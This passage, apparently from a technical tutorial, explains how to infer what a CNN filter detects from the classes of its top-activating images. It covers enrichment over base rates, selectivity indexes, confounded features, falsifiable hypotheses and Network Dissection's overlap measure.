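Counts of the dog breeds vary slightly. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) finds 126 dog-related classes. The official list, ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, also includes wild relatives such as the dingo and the African hunting dog, which may explain some of the difference. The base rate is 12% or 12.6%, depending on the count, and no conclusion about a filter should depend on that difference. There are so many breeds because the organisers replaced 90 other classes with them in 2012 to test whether programs could make fine distinctions.

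That decision also affects which filters the networks learn. Filters for snouts, ears and coats help a network tell 120 dog breeds apart, so it is likely to develop many of them, and a filter whose tally is full of dogs often does detect dog features. Malakhova, in *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, ran 300 pictures of faces, dogs, cars and face-like objects through VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and found more filters selective for dogs than for faces. She had expected this, because ImageNet has no class for people. Her threshold for calling a filter selective was very low (0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the comparison is only suggestive.

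For ImageNet, the usual source of groups is WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. The organisers chose the classes from it so that none was an ancestor of another. Each class has a chain of broader terms above it, so one can repeat the tally at every level, from single breeds up to all animals. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) uses a similar visual method, a heatmap of each filter's average response to each class. The classes are in the order of the hierarchy, so a filter that responds to a whole group shows up as a solid block. In GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the filters of an early layer could separate only broad groups, while those of a later layer could separate narrower ones.

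WordNet groups classes by meaning, but a filter responds to how things look. The top images for a filter that detects pointed, upright ears might show huskies, foxes and cats, and the smallest WordNet group that contains all three is carnivores, which also includes bears and otters. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) uses groups that follow appearance more closely, such as 31 toy dogs, 26 terriers and 9 dogs that resemble pugs, boxers or bulldogs. Some classes belong to more than one group, such as the Boston bull, which is in both the toy dog and pug groups. The counts for overlapping groups no longer add up to 100, but each can still be compared with its group's base rate.

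The groups should be fixed before looking at the list. With 1,000 classes, almost any handful of images suggests a category after the fact ("things with handles"), and a group assembled from the classes on the list will always look enriched. The groups can be simple. In the CIFAR-10 example, four of the ten classes are vehicles and six are animals, and the top 100 contains 95 vehicles, compared with 40 expected by chance. The enrichment is 2.4, which is lower than the 4.1 for automobiles alone but close to 2.5, the maximum for a group with a base rate of 0.4. Automobiles and trucks together have 78 images, compared with an expected 20, for an enrichment of 3.9.

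### Choosing k

Counts from a short list are noisy. In a random top 10 from CIFAR-10, each class has one image on average, and the expected number of classes with three or more is 0.7, so three automobiles out of ten would mean little. The pattern fades if the list is too long, and at k = 10,000 the list is the whole test set, so every enrichment is exactly 1. Long lists also make trivial differences statistically significant. At k = 1,000, the chance count is 100 with a standard deviation of 9, so 130 automobiles would be more than three standard deviations above chance, but an enrichment of 1.3 is very weak evidence of what the filter detects.

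When a dataset has many small classes, even a short list of top images can be informative, because classes rarely repeat by chance. Among 20 images drawn at random from the ImageNet validation set, the expected number of classes with two or more images is 0.2, compared with 4.7 among 100 images. Two images from the same class are therefore mildly interesting in a top 20, but not in a top 100. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* gives each neuron's top 20 of 50,000 images to a vision-language model (a program that can describe and compare pictures) to judge whether the neuron responds to one feature or several. It also checks how much the judgement depends on the number of images shown.

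Polysemantic filters are a reason to examine more of the top images. If a filter responds very strongly to one feature and less strongly to another, its top 20 images may show only the first. Bağcı and colleagues note that a higher k covers a broader range of activation strengths and may capture more of the concepts a unit responds to.

Some researchers set a minimum score instead of a fixed k, as Rafegas and colleagues did with their 70% rule. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) tests how much the cut-off matters. It uses an automatic reasoning system to generate candidate labels for each neuron from the images that score above a given fraction of the neuron's maximum, then measures how often other pictures of the labelled thing activate the neuron. Cut-offs at 80%, at 50% and at anything above zero gave similar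 results for the neurons tested, but a plain class tally could be more sensitive to the cut-off than these generated labels.

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) avoids choosing a single cut-off. For every activation threshold, it computes the entropy of the class labels of the images above that threshold. At a threshold of zero, every image is included, so the entropy is that of the whole probe set for any filter. As the threshold rises, the entropy of a selective filter falls, so a smaller area under the curve of entropy against threshold means a more selective filter. By this measure, class selectivity increased steadily from the first layer to the seventh in a network of AlexNet's design. Agrawal and colleagues used only the part of each photograph inside a hand-drawn box around an object, so that backgrounds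 could not produce the result.

Instead of plotting the full curve, one can count the classes in the same ranking at a few values of k, such as 20, 100 and 500, which takes less work. If automobiles and trucks lead at all three, their lead isn't due to the choice of k. If the leading class changes, the filter may also respond more weakly to a second feature, which would not show in a single tally.

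### Indexes built from the top images

A layer may have 512 filters and a network many layers, so researchers often reduce each tally to a single number, such as its entropy, and use it to choose which filters to examine more closely. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, used entropy to sort 24,576 neurons in the image-processing part of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The version they used is not a convolutional network, but the procedure is the same. They first tried CIFAR-10, but the photographs were too rich for the responses to be analysed easily. They then made 500 simple images of coloured shapes and, for each neuron, counted how often 16 features (five shapes, six colours and five positions) appeared in its top 30 images.

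The neurons with the lowest entropy had recognisable preferences, but a neuron can have low entropy and still respond to two features, as neuron 563 in the sixteenth layer did to circles and squares. High entropy is harder to interpret. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues point out that neurons with no clear pattern were probably not meaningless, because the features they respond to may have been rare or absent in the 500 images. For example, images of coloured shapes contain no fur to activate a neuron that detects it.

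Rafegas and colleagues take a different approach and count how many classes it takes to account for the filter's response. They start by weighting each image. If image j has activation score a_j and the filter's highest score is a_max, its weight is w_j = a_j/a_max, and the weighted frequency of class c is

$$f_c=\frac{\sum_{j\in c}w_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j}$$

where N is the number of top images, normally 100. For instance, take three images that score 50, 40 and 35, so that their weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.7. If the first is an automobile and the others are trucks, the frequency for automobile is 1/2.5 = 0.4, a little higher than its plain share of a third. They then sort the classes by frequency and find M, the smallest number of classes whose frequencies add up to a chosen threshold. The selectivity index is

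$$\gamma=\frac{N-M}{N-1}$$

It is 1 when a single class is enough (M = 1) and 0 when every image comes from a different class (M = N).

In VGG-M, trained on ImageNet, filters in the shallow layers were generally not class-selective, although one in the second layer was highly selective for digital clocks. In the third convolutional layer, about 5% of filters were quite selective, including one for cardoons, a thistle-like plant. By the fifth layer, more than half had an index above 0.6, which corresponds to at most 40 classes in the top 100 images, and one in five had top images from fewer than 20 classes. A random list would contain about 95 classes and have an index near 0.05, so these filters' top images come from far fewer classes than expected by chance. But 40 classes is still a lot, so "selective" here does not mean that a filter detects one kind of object.

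These results use a threshold of 1, so the frequencies of the included classes must add up to the whole. Every class with at least one image therefore has to be included, however weakly that image excited the filter, so the weights make no difference and M is just the number of different classes among the top images. For example, suppose one filter has 61 ladybirds in its top 100 and one image from each of 39 other classes, while another has two or three images from each of 40 classes. Both have M = 40 and an index of 0.61, although most people would call only the first a ladybird filter. Entropy separates them, giving 8 effective classes for the first and 39 for the second. A threshold below 1, such as 0.9, would leave out some of the stray images and restore the effect of the weights.

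The index is also unsuitable for probe sets with few classes. CIFAR-10 has ten, so M can't be more than 10, and with N = 100 and every class counted, the lowest possible value is

$$\gamma_{\min}=\frac{100-10}{100-1}=0.91$$

The worked example has images from eight classes, which gives 92/99 = 0.93. On its own, this value would suggest an extremely selective filter, but a random list containing all ten classes would score 0.91. Replacing N in the formula with the number of classes would spread the values out again, giving (10 − 8)/(10 − 1) = 0.22 for the example and 0 for a list with all ten classes. Even 0.22 understates the pattern, because the single dog, cat and frog each count as much as the 41 automobiles.

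### Averages over whole classes

Other methods do not look at the top of the list at all. They average the filter's response over every image of a class and compare the averages. Nguyen, Hagenmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, use these averages to attach class names to filters, a method they call FilTag. They scale all the activations in a layer to between 0 and 1, take the mean of each feature map, and then take the mean over all images of the class:

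$$z_c=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c}\bar a(d)$$

where D_c is the set of images of class c and ā(d) is the mean of the scaled feature map for image d. For each class, they find the filters in the layer with the highest averages and tag them with the class's name. They take either a fixed number of filters or a fixed percentage.

In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, with one filter chosen per class, some of the tags are easy to interpret. Filter 150 has a single tag, cannon. Filter 288 has goldfinch, toucan and European fire salamander, all of which have yellow and black markings. Filter 95 has table lamp, lampshade and yurt, which share a tapering outline. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 100 filters by hand and found a common theme in the tags of 88%. They do not report trying their review on randomly assigned tags. Such a control, like Bolukbasi and colleagues' random mixtures of neurons,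 would make the figure more convincing.

FilTag chooses filters for each class, whereas a tally of top images finds classes for each filter, so a FilTag tag doesn't show that a filter is selective. If each class tags one filter, 1,000 classes produce 1,000 tags across the layer's 512 filters, however selective those filters are. A filter that responds strongly to everything can collect many tags, while one that responds only to pomeranians, but less strongly than other filters in the layer, may get none. Choosing more filters per class makes this worse. When each class tags the top quarter of the layer, the average filter has 250 tags, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that tags become harder to interpret as their number grows. They also note that tags cannot directly describe a part such as an ear or a wing, because they are class names. A tally has the same limitation.

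One of their examples shows another problem with class names. A photograph labelled "mortarboard" also shows an academic gown, and VGG16 classified it as a gown with 83.8% confidence. In a tally, this picture would count only towards mortarboards, even if the gown's cloth excited the filter.

The most widely used index of this kind comes from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compute the average response to each class and then

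$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the mean response to all the other classes. The index is 0 if every class has the same average and 1 if only one class excites the filter at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, spell out the order of operations: apply the ReLU, average over the feature map, average over each class, and add a tiny constant to the denominator in case a filter never responds. The ReLU matters because negative averages could push the index outside its range. Both papers use the index to ask whether a network needs its selective filters.

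Morcos and colleagues warn that a unit with a little information about every class has a low index. The index is also a poor measure of how many classes excite the filter. If one breed of dog has an average response of 2.0 and the other 999 ImageNet classes average 0.4, the index is 1.6/2.4 = 0.67. If all 120 breeds average 2.0 and the other 880 classes average 0.4, μ_rest rises only to 0.59 and the index is 0.54. A filter for one breed and a filter for all dogs therefore get fairly similar values.

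Averages and top images can also point to different classes. Take a probe set of 15 images in three classes, and keep the top two:

| Class | Activation scores | Class mean | Images in top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | **4.4** | 0 |
| automobile | 9, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 3.4 | **2** |
| frog | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Horse has the highest mean, but the top two images are both automobiles. The selectivity index is (4.4 − 1.9)/(4.4 + 1.9) = 0.40, with horse as the preferred class. The filter might detect wheels, which are visible in only two of the automobile pictures, and respond moderately to some curve that nearly every horse has. Both answers are correct, because the mean describes the filter's response to a typical picture of a class and the top images show what produces its strongest responses. When a filter detects a small part that many pictures hide, its class mean will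 often be low.

Malakhova's measure lies between the two approaches because it includes every image but gives more weight to strong responses. She takes the maximum of each feature map, as in many rankings, and rescales each filter's scores from 0 to 1. She then divides the total for one category by the total for all images. In the table, the horses account for 22 of the total of 41, or 0.54, and the automobiles for 0.41. She notes that the categories need not be the same size. However, a larger category will have a larger share even if the filter ignores category, so the result still has to be compared with the base rate.

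The top images are the better starting point for finding out what a filter detects, because they are the most likely to show the feature clearly. The class means are a useful check, and the same scores provide them. If automobile leads on both measures, the case for a link with automobiles is stronger. If the two disagree, as in the table, the images from the class with the highest mean also need checking. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares several such measures of selectivity.

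## Turning the class counts into a hypothesis

A class label describes a whole photograph, but a filter's highest activation comes from one patch of it, so the class counts narrow down the candidates but don't identify the feature. For example, the digital-clock filter that Rafegas and colleagues found in VGG-M is in the second layer, where the receptive field is 27 pixels square, or about 1.5% of an image 224 pixels square. Few clocks would fit in that patch. The filter more likely responds to the glowing bars that make up the digits, and digital clocks lead its counts because little else in ImageNet has them.

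### What different tallies suggest

When one class supplies most of the top images, the feature is common in that class and rare elsewhere. The feature could be the whole object, a part unique to that object, or the place where people usually photograph it. A small receptive field, as with the clocks, makes the whole object unlikely but leaves the other two possible.

When several related classes top the counts, the filter usually detects something they share and ignores what distinguishes them. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a study of filters in InceptionV1, describes a late-layer unit that responds to many kinds of ball, although the balls look quite different. The filter in the last section's CIFAR-10 example is another case, since 78 of its top 100 images show road vehicles.

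Sometimes the leading classes are unrelated objects, and it is best to ignore the labels and look for a part, colour, texture or background that the patches share. For example, a filter whose leading classes are sheep, golf balls and park benches may be responding to grass. Colour is worth checking at any depth. Rafegas and colleagues measured how far the colours in each filter's average patch departed from grey, and classed about 40% of first-layer filters and 30% of second-layer filters as colour-selective. In deeper layers the figure was still around 20%, and one fourth-layer filter responded to red mushrooms.

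A tally can also split into two groups. One unit in *Feature Visualization* responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. The most likely explanation is a polysemantic filter, but the groups may share something that nobody has noticed. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found a filter that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. They thought it responded to several kinds of stimulus, possibly because of a more complex pattern that people do not recognise. Wheels, legs and paws all touch the ground, so contact with the ground would be an obvious candidate to test.

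A nearly flat tally is the hardest to interpret. The filter may detect something that occurs in every class, such as an edge or a blurred background. Alternatively, the probe set may contain few examples of the feature, or the filter may have no simple description. Crops that all show the same edge or blur can confirm the first explanation. If the crops have nothing in common, the counts can't distinguish between the other two, and the next step is to try a different probe set.

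### Four explanations for the road vehicles

Wheels, road surfaces, boxy outlines and long horizontal edges are common in pictures of both automobiles and trucks, so a filter that detects any one of them could produce the tally. Each possibility leads to different expectations about the crops around the filter's strongest responses, the 22 top images that do not show road vehicles, and the automobile images with the lowest scores.

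| Feature | Crops | The 22 exceptions | Lowest-scoring automobiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | A dark disc, at much the same place in each crop | Airplanes with their landing gear down, a horse pulling a cart; hardly any ships | Wheels hidden, or outside the frame |
| Road surface | Mostly tarmac, sometimes with no vehicle in the crop | Airplanes on runways, ships beside a quay, a cat on a pavement | Cars on grass, or cut out against white |
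| Boxy outline | The corner of a roof or cab against the background | Ferries and container ships; few airplanes | Rounded sports cars, close-ups with no visible outline |
| Long horizontal edges | A roofline, sill or bumper, at any height | Hulls, waterlines, fuselages, a fence behind a horse | Cars seen head-on or at an angle |

The class counts slightly favor horizontal edges over the other three candidates, even before we look at any crops. Ships and airplanes are both unexpectedly common among the exceptions. The nine ships fit horizontal edges well and boxy outlines fairly well, but they are evidence against wheels, which ships don't have. The eight airplanes fit wheels, horizontal edges and road surface, but airplanes are not very boxy.

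The next step is to look at the crops. They are the quickest way to check for road surface, because a filter for tarmac should often activate most strongly below or beside the vehicle. They are less useful for separating the other three features, because CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels square and a crop 12 pixels wide from the lower half of a car can easily contain a wheel, a sill and a corner of the bodywork.

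A crop can also show that an apparent exception fits the pattern. If a picture labelled "ship" has a lorry on the quay and the filter's maximum lies on the lorry, the picture belongs with the 78 vehicles.

### Why the exceptions are more informative

People tend to look at the typical images first, because they are the most numerous and the easiest to understand. But typical images are what suggested the candidates, so every candidate accounts for them. The standard rule for weighing two hypotheses against each other makes this precise:

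$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\prod_i\frac{P(d_i\mid H_1)}{P(d_i\mid H_2)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds of H₁ against H₂ after seeing the images. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand, and each image d_i multiplies them by its probability under H₁ divided by its probability under H₂. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the filter detects horizontal edges, and H₂ that it detects wheels. A side view of a car is about equally likely to reach the top 100 under either hypothesis, so its ratio is close to 1, and 41 such images barely change the odds. Suppose a ship is five times as likely to reach the top 100 under H₁ as under H₂. Three ships then multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

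The five is a guess, and the multiplication assumes that the pictures are independent, which three photographs of the same harbour are not. But the comparison with the cars doesn't depend on the exact figure. A few exceptions can be enough to choose between two hypotheses that fit dozens of typical images equally well.

*Feature Visualization* describes a mid-level unit of InceptionV1 that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, judging from a computer-generated image made to excite it. When the same technique produced a more varied set of images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit detected fur. The photographs that excited it included one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to that of dog fur. The spoon helps decide between the two readings because it fits only fur, while a photograph of a dog's head fits both.

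A single odd image is weak evidence, since it may be mislabeled or may excite the filter through a second feature. The evidence is stronger when several odd images have something in common.

Low-scoring images from the leading class are the opposite kind of exception. Only 41 of the test set's 1,000 automobiles are in the top 100, which leaves 959 to look through. If the filter detects wheels, a car with two large, clear wheels should not score near zero. One that does either is evidence against the wheel hypothesis or contains something that suppresses the filter.

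Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show in *What is Missing?* that suppression of this kind is a real possibility. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. To build such a neuron, a network needs only a positive weight from a detector for one feature and a negative weight from a detector for another. The neuron then responds to the first feature when the second is missing. The top-ranked images contain as little as possible of the suppressing feature, so they can't show what it is.

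Suppose that our filter responds to wheels and that foliage suppresses it. Its top images would show cars in treeless streets, and a reader might well conclude that it responds only when a road is present. Low scores for cars under trees with visible wheels would suggest suppression but not prove it, because those cars may also be smaller or darker than the rest. Hesse and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that label a neuron "not X" because its active regions do not overlap with X in a set of photographs. Only adding X and seeing the activation fall would establish that X suppresses the neuron.

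### Features that appear together in photographs

Cars stand on roads, so a filter for wheels and a filter for tarmac may produce nearly the same list. This is confounding: two features occur together so often that the counts can't show which of them matters. How bad the problem is depends on how many pictures contain one feature without the other. Suppose that someone has gone through the 2,000 road vehicles in the CIFAR-10 test set and sorted them by whether wheels and road are visible. With invented numbers, and assuming that every picture with the right feature has the same chance of reaching the top 100, the 78 vehicles should divide like this:

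| Visible in the picture | Pictures | Expected in top 100 if the filter detects wheels | If it detects road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels and road | 1,700 | 70 | 75 |
| Wheels only | 200 | 8 | 0 |
| Road only | 60 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The first row has 85% of the pictures but is almost useless, since a difference between 70 and 75 is well within chance. The evidence comes from the 260 pictures in the two middle rows. If both of those rows were empty, the two hypotheses would predict the same counts, and a larger probe set with the same gap would not help. One would have to find or make pictures that show wheels without road, or road without wheels.

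The table also fits a third possibility, that the filter detects the place where a tyre meets the road. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found filters that responded to regions straddling a part and the background beside it. A tyre-and-road filter would put all 78 vehicles in the first row, so an empty second row would not show that the filter detects road alone.

Zeiler and Fergus found a clear case in the fifth layer of their network. Judged by their objects, the nine patches that most excited one filter "appear to have little in common." To see what the filter responded to, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer, back to an image. The reconstructions showed the grass in the background instead of the objects in front.

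In Zeiler and Fergus's grey-square tests on three other photographs, the feature map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the reconstruction, so the method seems to pick out the right part of the image. This reasonably supports the grass reading, though they did not report testing this filter on grass alone. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also found grass filters, which responded to grass in pictures of most of the classes that people photograph outdoors. Counting classes for such a filter would give a list of outdoor objects, from which one might wrongly conclude that it detects animals.

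The confounding feature can be the style of a photograph rather than an object in it. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained a network with AlexNet's architecture without human labels, by repeatedly grouping images according to the network's own outputs and training it to predict the groups. They then searched 10 million Flickr photographs for the nine that most excited each of several filters in the last convolutional layer. Some filters' top images closely matched object classes. Other filters seemed to respond to photographic style, such as background blur (filter 119) and depth-of-field effects (filter 182).

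Caron and colleagues are right to say "seem", because nine images per filter can't establish what the filter detects. A class count could also mislead here. Photographers blur the background behind birds, insects and flowers much more often than behind buildings, so a filter that detects blur could have many small animals in its class count, with fairly high enrichment, while responding to nothing in the animals themselves.

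In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) measured how often units that support an object class respond to the object's surroundings. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, which tends to make its units easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the network's score for the class. For each class and unit, five online workers saw the five images that most excited the unit among those the network had assigned to the class, along with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to excite the unit more. The workers decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

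In 160 of the 1,160 cases, spread across 93 of the 232 classes, the majority chose a separate object or the background. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires in front of it. When Singla and Feizi altered the image to raise the unit's activation, the changes showed that the unit was responding to the wires. Naming the unit after the class of its images would have made it a cougar detector.

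Singla and Feizi chose these late units because they matter to a class, so the proportion may be quite different for filters in the middle of a network. The workers also judged only five images per case. Still, when Singla and Feizi extended the workers' judgements to the 65 images of the class that most excited each unit, a second study with workers found them 95% accurate. Brain researchers have the same difficulty, since a brain region's strong response to a concept may come from accompanying visual or semantic cues (*From Activation to Specificity*, 2026).

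### Writing a claim that could fail

"This is a vehicle filter" is a poor hypothesis because almost any result would be compatible with it. If the filter responded to buses, that would confirm it, and if it responded to a shed, one could say that the shed looks like a van. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that much work on neural networks is similarly vague, and they rewrite a sample hypothesis in stages to make it testable. The first version claims that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function, which no experiment could refute. The final version predicts that silencing neurons selective for a feature will lower accuracy on images that contain it, in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and specifies what should happen if the rival explanation is correct.

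We can do the same for our filter. The evidence slightly favors horizontal edges, so we might claim that, in photographs like those in CIFAR-10, the filter responds to a long, roughly horizontal edge between a light area and a dark one, whatever object the edge belongs to. Four predictions follow from this claim.

1. At least 80 of the top 100 crops contain such an edge, and clearly fewer crops taken at random from the same photographs do.
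2. At least 18 of the 22 exceptions contain one too.
3. If one picks a side view and a head-on view of a car at random, the side view has the higher score at least four times out of five.
4. Side views with hidden wheels score about as high as side views with visible ones.

The first prediction needs its comparison because pictures of vehicles are full of horizontal edges. If 75 of 100 random crops contained one, a count of 80 would mean very little. The fourth prediction is needed because side views show both long edges and wheels, so the third prediction would also come true for a wheel filter.

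The thresholds are arbitrary, but choosing them before looking at the images stops people from adjusting them afterwards. It also helps to split the probe set in half at the start, form the hypothesis on one half and check it on the other. Otherwise people would use the same top 100 images to form the hypothesis and to test it.

### Errors on the reader's side

It is easy to name a filter from the first few images and then see what you named in all the others. Leavitt and Morcos compare inspecting such pictures to a Rorschach test, in which people find what they already had in mind, and advise researchers to "question their 'wow'". One precaution is to write down at least three candidate names before going past the tenth image. Another is to ask a second person to name the filter without telling them the name already chosen.

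Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured how much a short list of images can overstate what a filter detects. They studied the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that others had retrained to detect objects. For each filter and each of 16 object classes, an annotator looked at the ten images of the class that excited the filter most. If the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven of them, the annotator named it. By this test, the layer had filters for 59 of the dataset's 105 labelled object parts. A second test used every image in the dataset and penalised responses in the wrong places. Only 34 parts passed, even though the researchers let filters work in combination and trained a separate program to correct the position and size of the detected areas. The second test was stricter in several ways, so the length of the list does not explain the whole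 difference. Still, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that earlier studies reported so many part detectors partly because they looked at only a few strong responses.

Another common error is to prefer the names of objects, which come to mind first because the class labels are nouns. *Feature Visualization* shows four mid-level units whose top photographs and computer-generated images suggest different things, with captions such as "Baseball—or stripes?" and "Buildings—or sky?". Automatic labelling can have the same problem. *LINE* (2026), which introduces a method that names neurons with the help of a language model, labels one neuron "aquatic biome" where other methods proposed "snorkeling" or "coelenterate" (the group that includes jellyfish). All three names fit pictures full of blue water, but the last two also imply that the neuron detects a diver or an animal.

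Specialists disagree about the term "object detector". *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* describes a field in which some researchers report units that respond to a single kind of object, others report object detectors in a looser sense, and others think that networks represent an object across many units. A modest description is safer at this stage. The evidence for a wheel filter is likely to support no more than "dark disc on a lighter ground", which can be changed to "wheel" if plates and portholes turn out not to excite the filter.

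The last error is showing others an unrepresentative selection of filters. In the study by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, an average of 7% of the filters, or 18 of 256, responded consistently to a part of a given object class. Another 3% responded to a background such as grass, road or sky, and 10% to something else, most often a colour or texture. For 78%, the annotators found no consistent concept. A figure with a dozen filters could therefore contain only convincing part detectors and give a false impression of the layer.

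This can happen without any intention to mislead. On average, each object class had about nine filters that strongly affected the network's score for it, and 40% of those responded to parts. Someone who looked only at important filters would find a far higher proportion of part detectors than someone who looked at all filters, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues think this may also have influenced earlier reports. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where an example lies in the full distribution. For a layer of filters, that means choosing some at random before looking at any, and reporting how many had a tally that nobody could explain.

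## Describing the feature in finer terms than class labels

The best guess so far is that the vehicle filter detects long horizontal edges. Counting classes could not have produced this description because CIFAR-10 has no such class, so someone had to look at the crops and write it. To make this step more systematic, researchers have paid crowds of people to name filters, labelled the parts, materials and colours in a probe set, taken descriptive phrases from captions and, most recently, had language models write the descriptions.

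### Names from people

Zhou and colleagues paid workers to name units and showed them only the part of each image that had excited the unit. The workers could use any words they liked, because a fixed list might have excluded unexpected themes. After typing a name such as "vertical lines", a worker marked the images that did not fit it. The fraction of the 60 images that did fit is the top-k share for that name. About 60% of units passed the 75% threshold, which means that more than 45 of their images fit the name.

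To catch careless workers, Zhou and colleagues added three images with strongly negative scores, which each worker had to mark as misfits before submitting the task. This check does not catch names that are too broad. The same worker chose the name and judged the fit, so "outdoor scene" might pass where "wet pavement" would fail. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed a second group of raters the names that a first group had accepted. The second group accepted 91% of the names for the fifth convolutional layer, but only 76% to 83% for the four layers before it.

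The main drawback is the labour. AlexNet has 1,376 convolutional filters, so naming them all this way takes 82,560 judgements about images. The work has to be repeated for each newly trained network because its filters are different.

### Labels for every pixel

Network Dissection has people label regions of the images in a probe set instead of labelling each filter. They do this once, and a program can then compare the labelled regions with any filter in any network. Bau and colleagues built the Broden collection for this purpose from five existing ones. It has labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The labels can overlap, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

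The program labels a filter in four steps:

1. Record the filter's feature map for every image.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the values exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the filter's mask.
4. Measure how well the mask overlaps the region for each concept, and keep the concept with the best overlap.

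The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c=\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

where M(x) is the filter's mask in image x and L_c(x) is the region with label c. The sums include only images that have some label of the same kind, such as a part label when c is a part. Bau and colleagues call the filter a detector for the concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

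A hypothetical set of 1,000 images, each 100 by 100 pixels, contains 10 million pixels. The filter's mask covers 0.5% of them, or 50,000.

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap with the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 / 110,000 = 0.18 |
| car | 600,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 / 620,000 = 0.05 |
| road | 1,500,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 / 1,532,000 = 0.01 |

Wheel and car both pass, and the filter gets the label "wheel" because its IoU is higher.

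The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient for small concepts. A filter could reach it for wheels with an overlap of 5,000 pixels, although only a tenth of its mask would then lie on wheels and the mask would cover only a sixteenth of the wheel area. The label "wheel detector" would still be informative, because a mask placed at random would have an IoU below 0.005 for any concept, but it would mean only that the filter's strongest responses fall on wheels much more often than they would by chance.

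For large concepts, the same cut-off can be impossible to reach. If the whole mask lay on road, the IoU would be 50,000 / 1,500,000 = 0.03, which is below 0.04. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels cannot reach 0.04 for any concept that covers more than about an eighth of them. Broden gives every pixel one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers 9% of the pixels, and the most common colours may well cover too many for a mask this size to reach the cut-off.

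The share of filters that get a label depends on the cut-off, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, so it is more useful to know how many of the labels people accept. Raters looked at 15 images for each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. They first judged the names that people had given the units, and then the automatic labels for the units whose human names they had accepted:

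| Layer | Units with an accepted human name | Automatic labels accepted for these units | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 22% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 28% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 35% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 40% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 54% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. It is a minimum, because some units without an accepted human name may have had a good automatic label. In the middle layers, the method gave an acceptable description to at least 35% to 40% of the units.

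Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden's vocabulary, which has too few colours and textures. People described one unit in the fourth layer as "horizontal lines", but the automatic method labelled it "crosswalk" because the vocabulary lacked the right term. Our vehicle filter could easily get the same label.

Network Dissection passes the random-mixture test that human readers failed in the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of the fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them, the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, even though they carried the same information. The overlap score therefore depends on something particular to individual filters, which is a good reason to study filters one at a time. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concludes that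 single units are much easier to interpret than expected by chance.

### Phrases from captions

Outlining every object is expensive, and captions are much cheaper. Guo and Farrell (2018), in *Semantic Network Interpretation*, use a collection of nearly 12,000 bird photographs with five captions each. A program extracts pairs of an adjective and a noun from the captions, such as "orange beak", which gives 9,649 attributes. Each filter in the last convolutional layer then gets a score for every attribute:

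$$p(t\mid f)\;\propto\; w_t\sum_{x_j\ni t} s_f(x_j)$$

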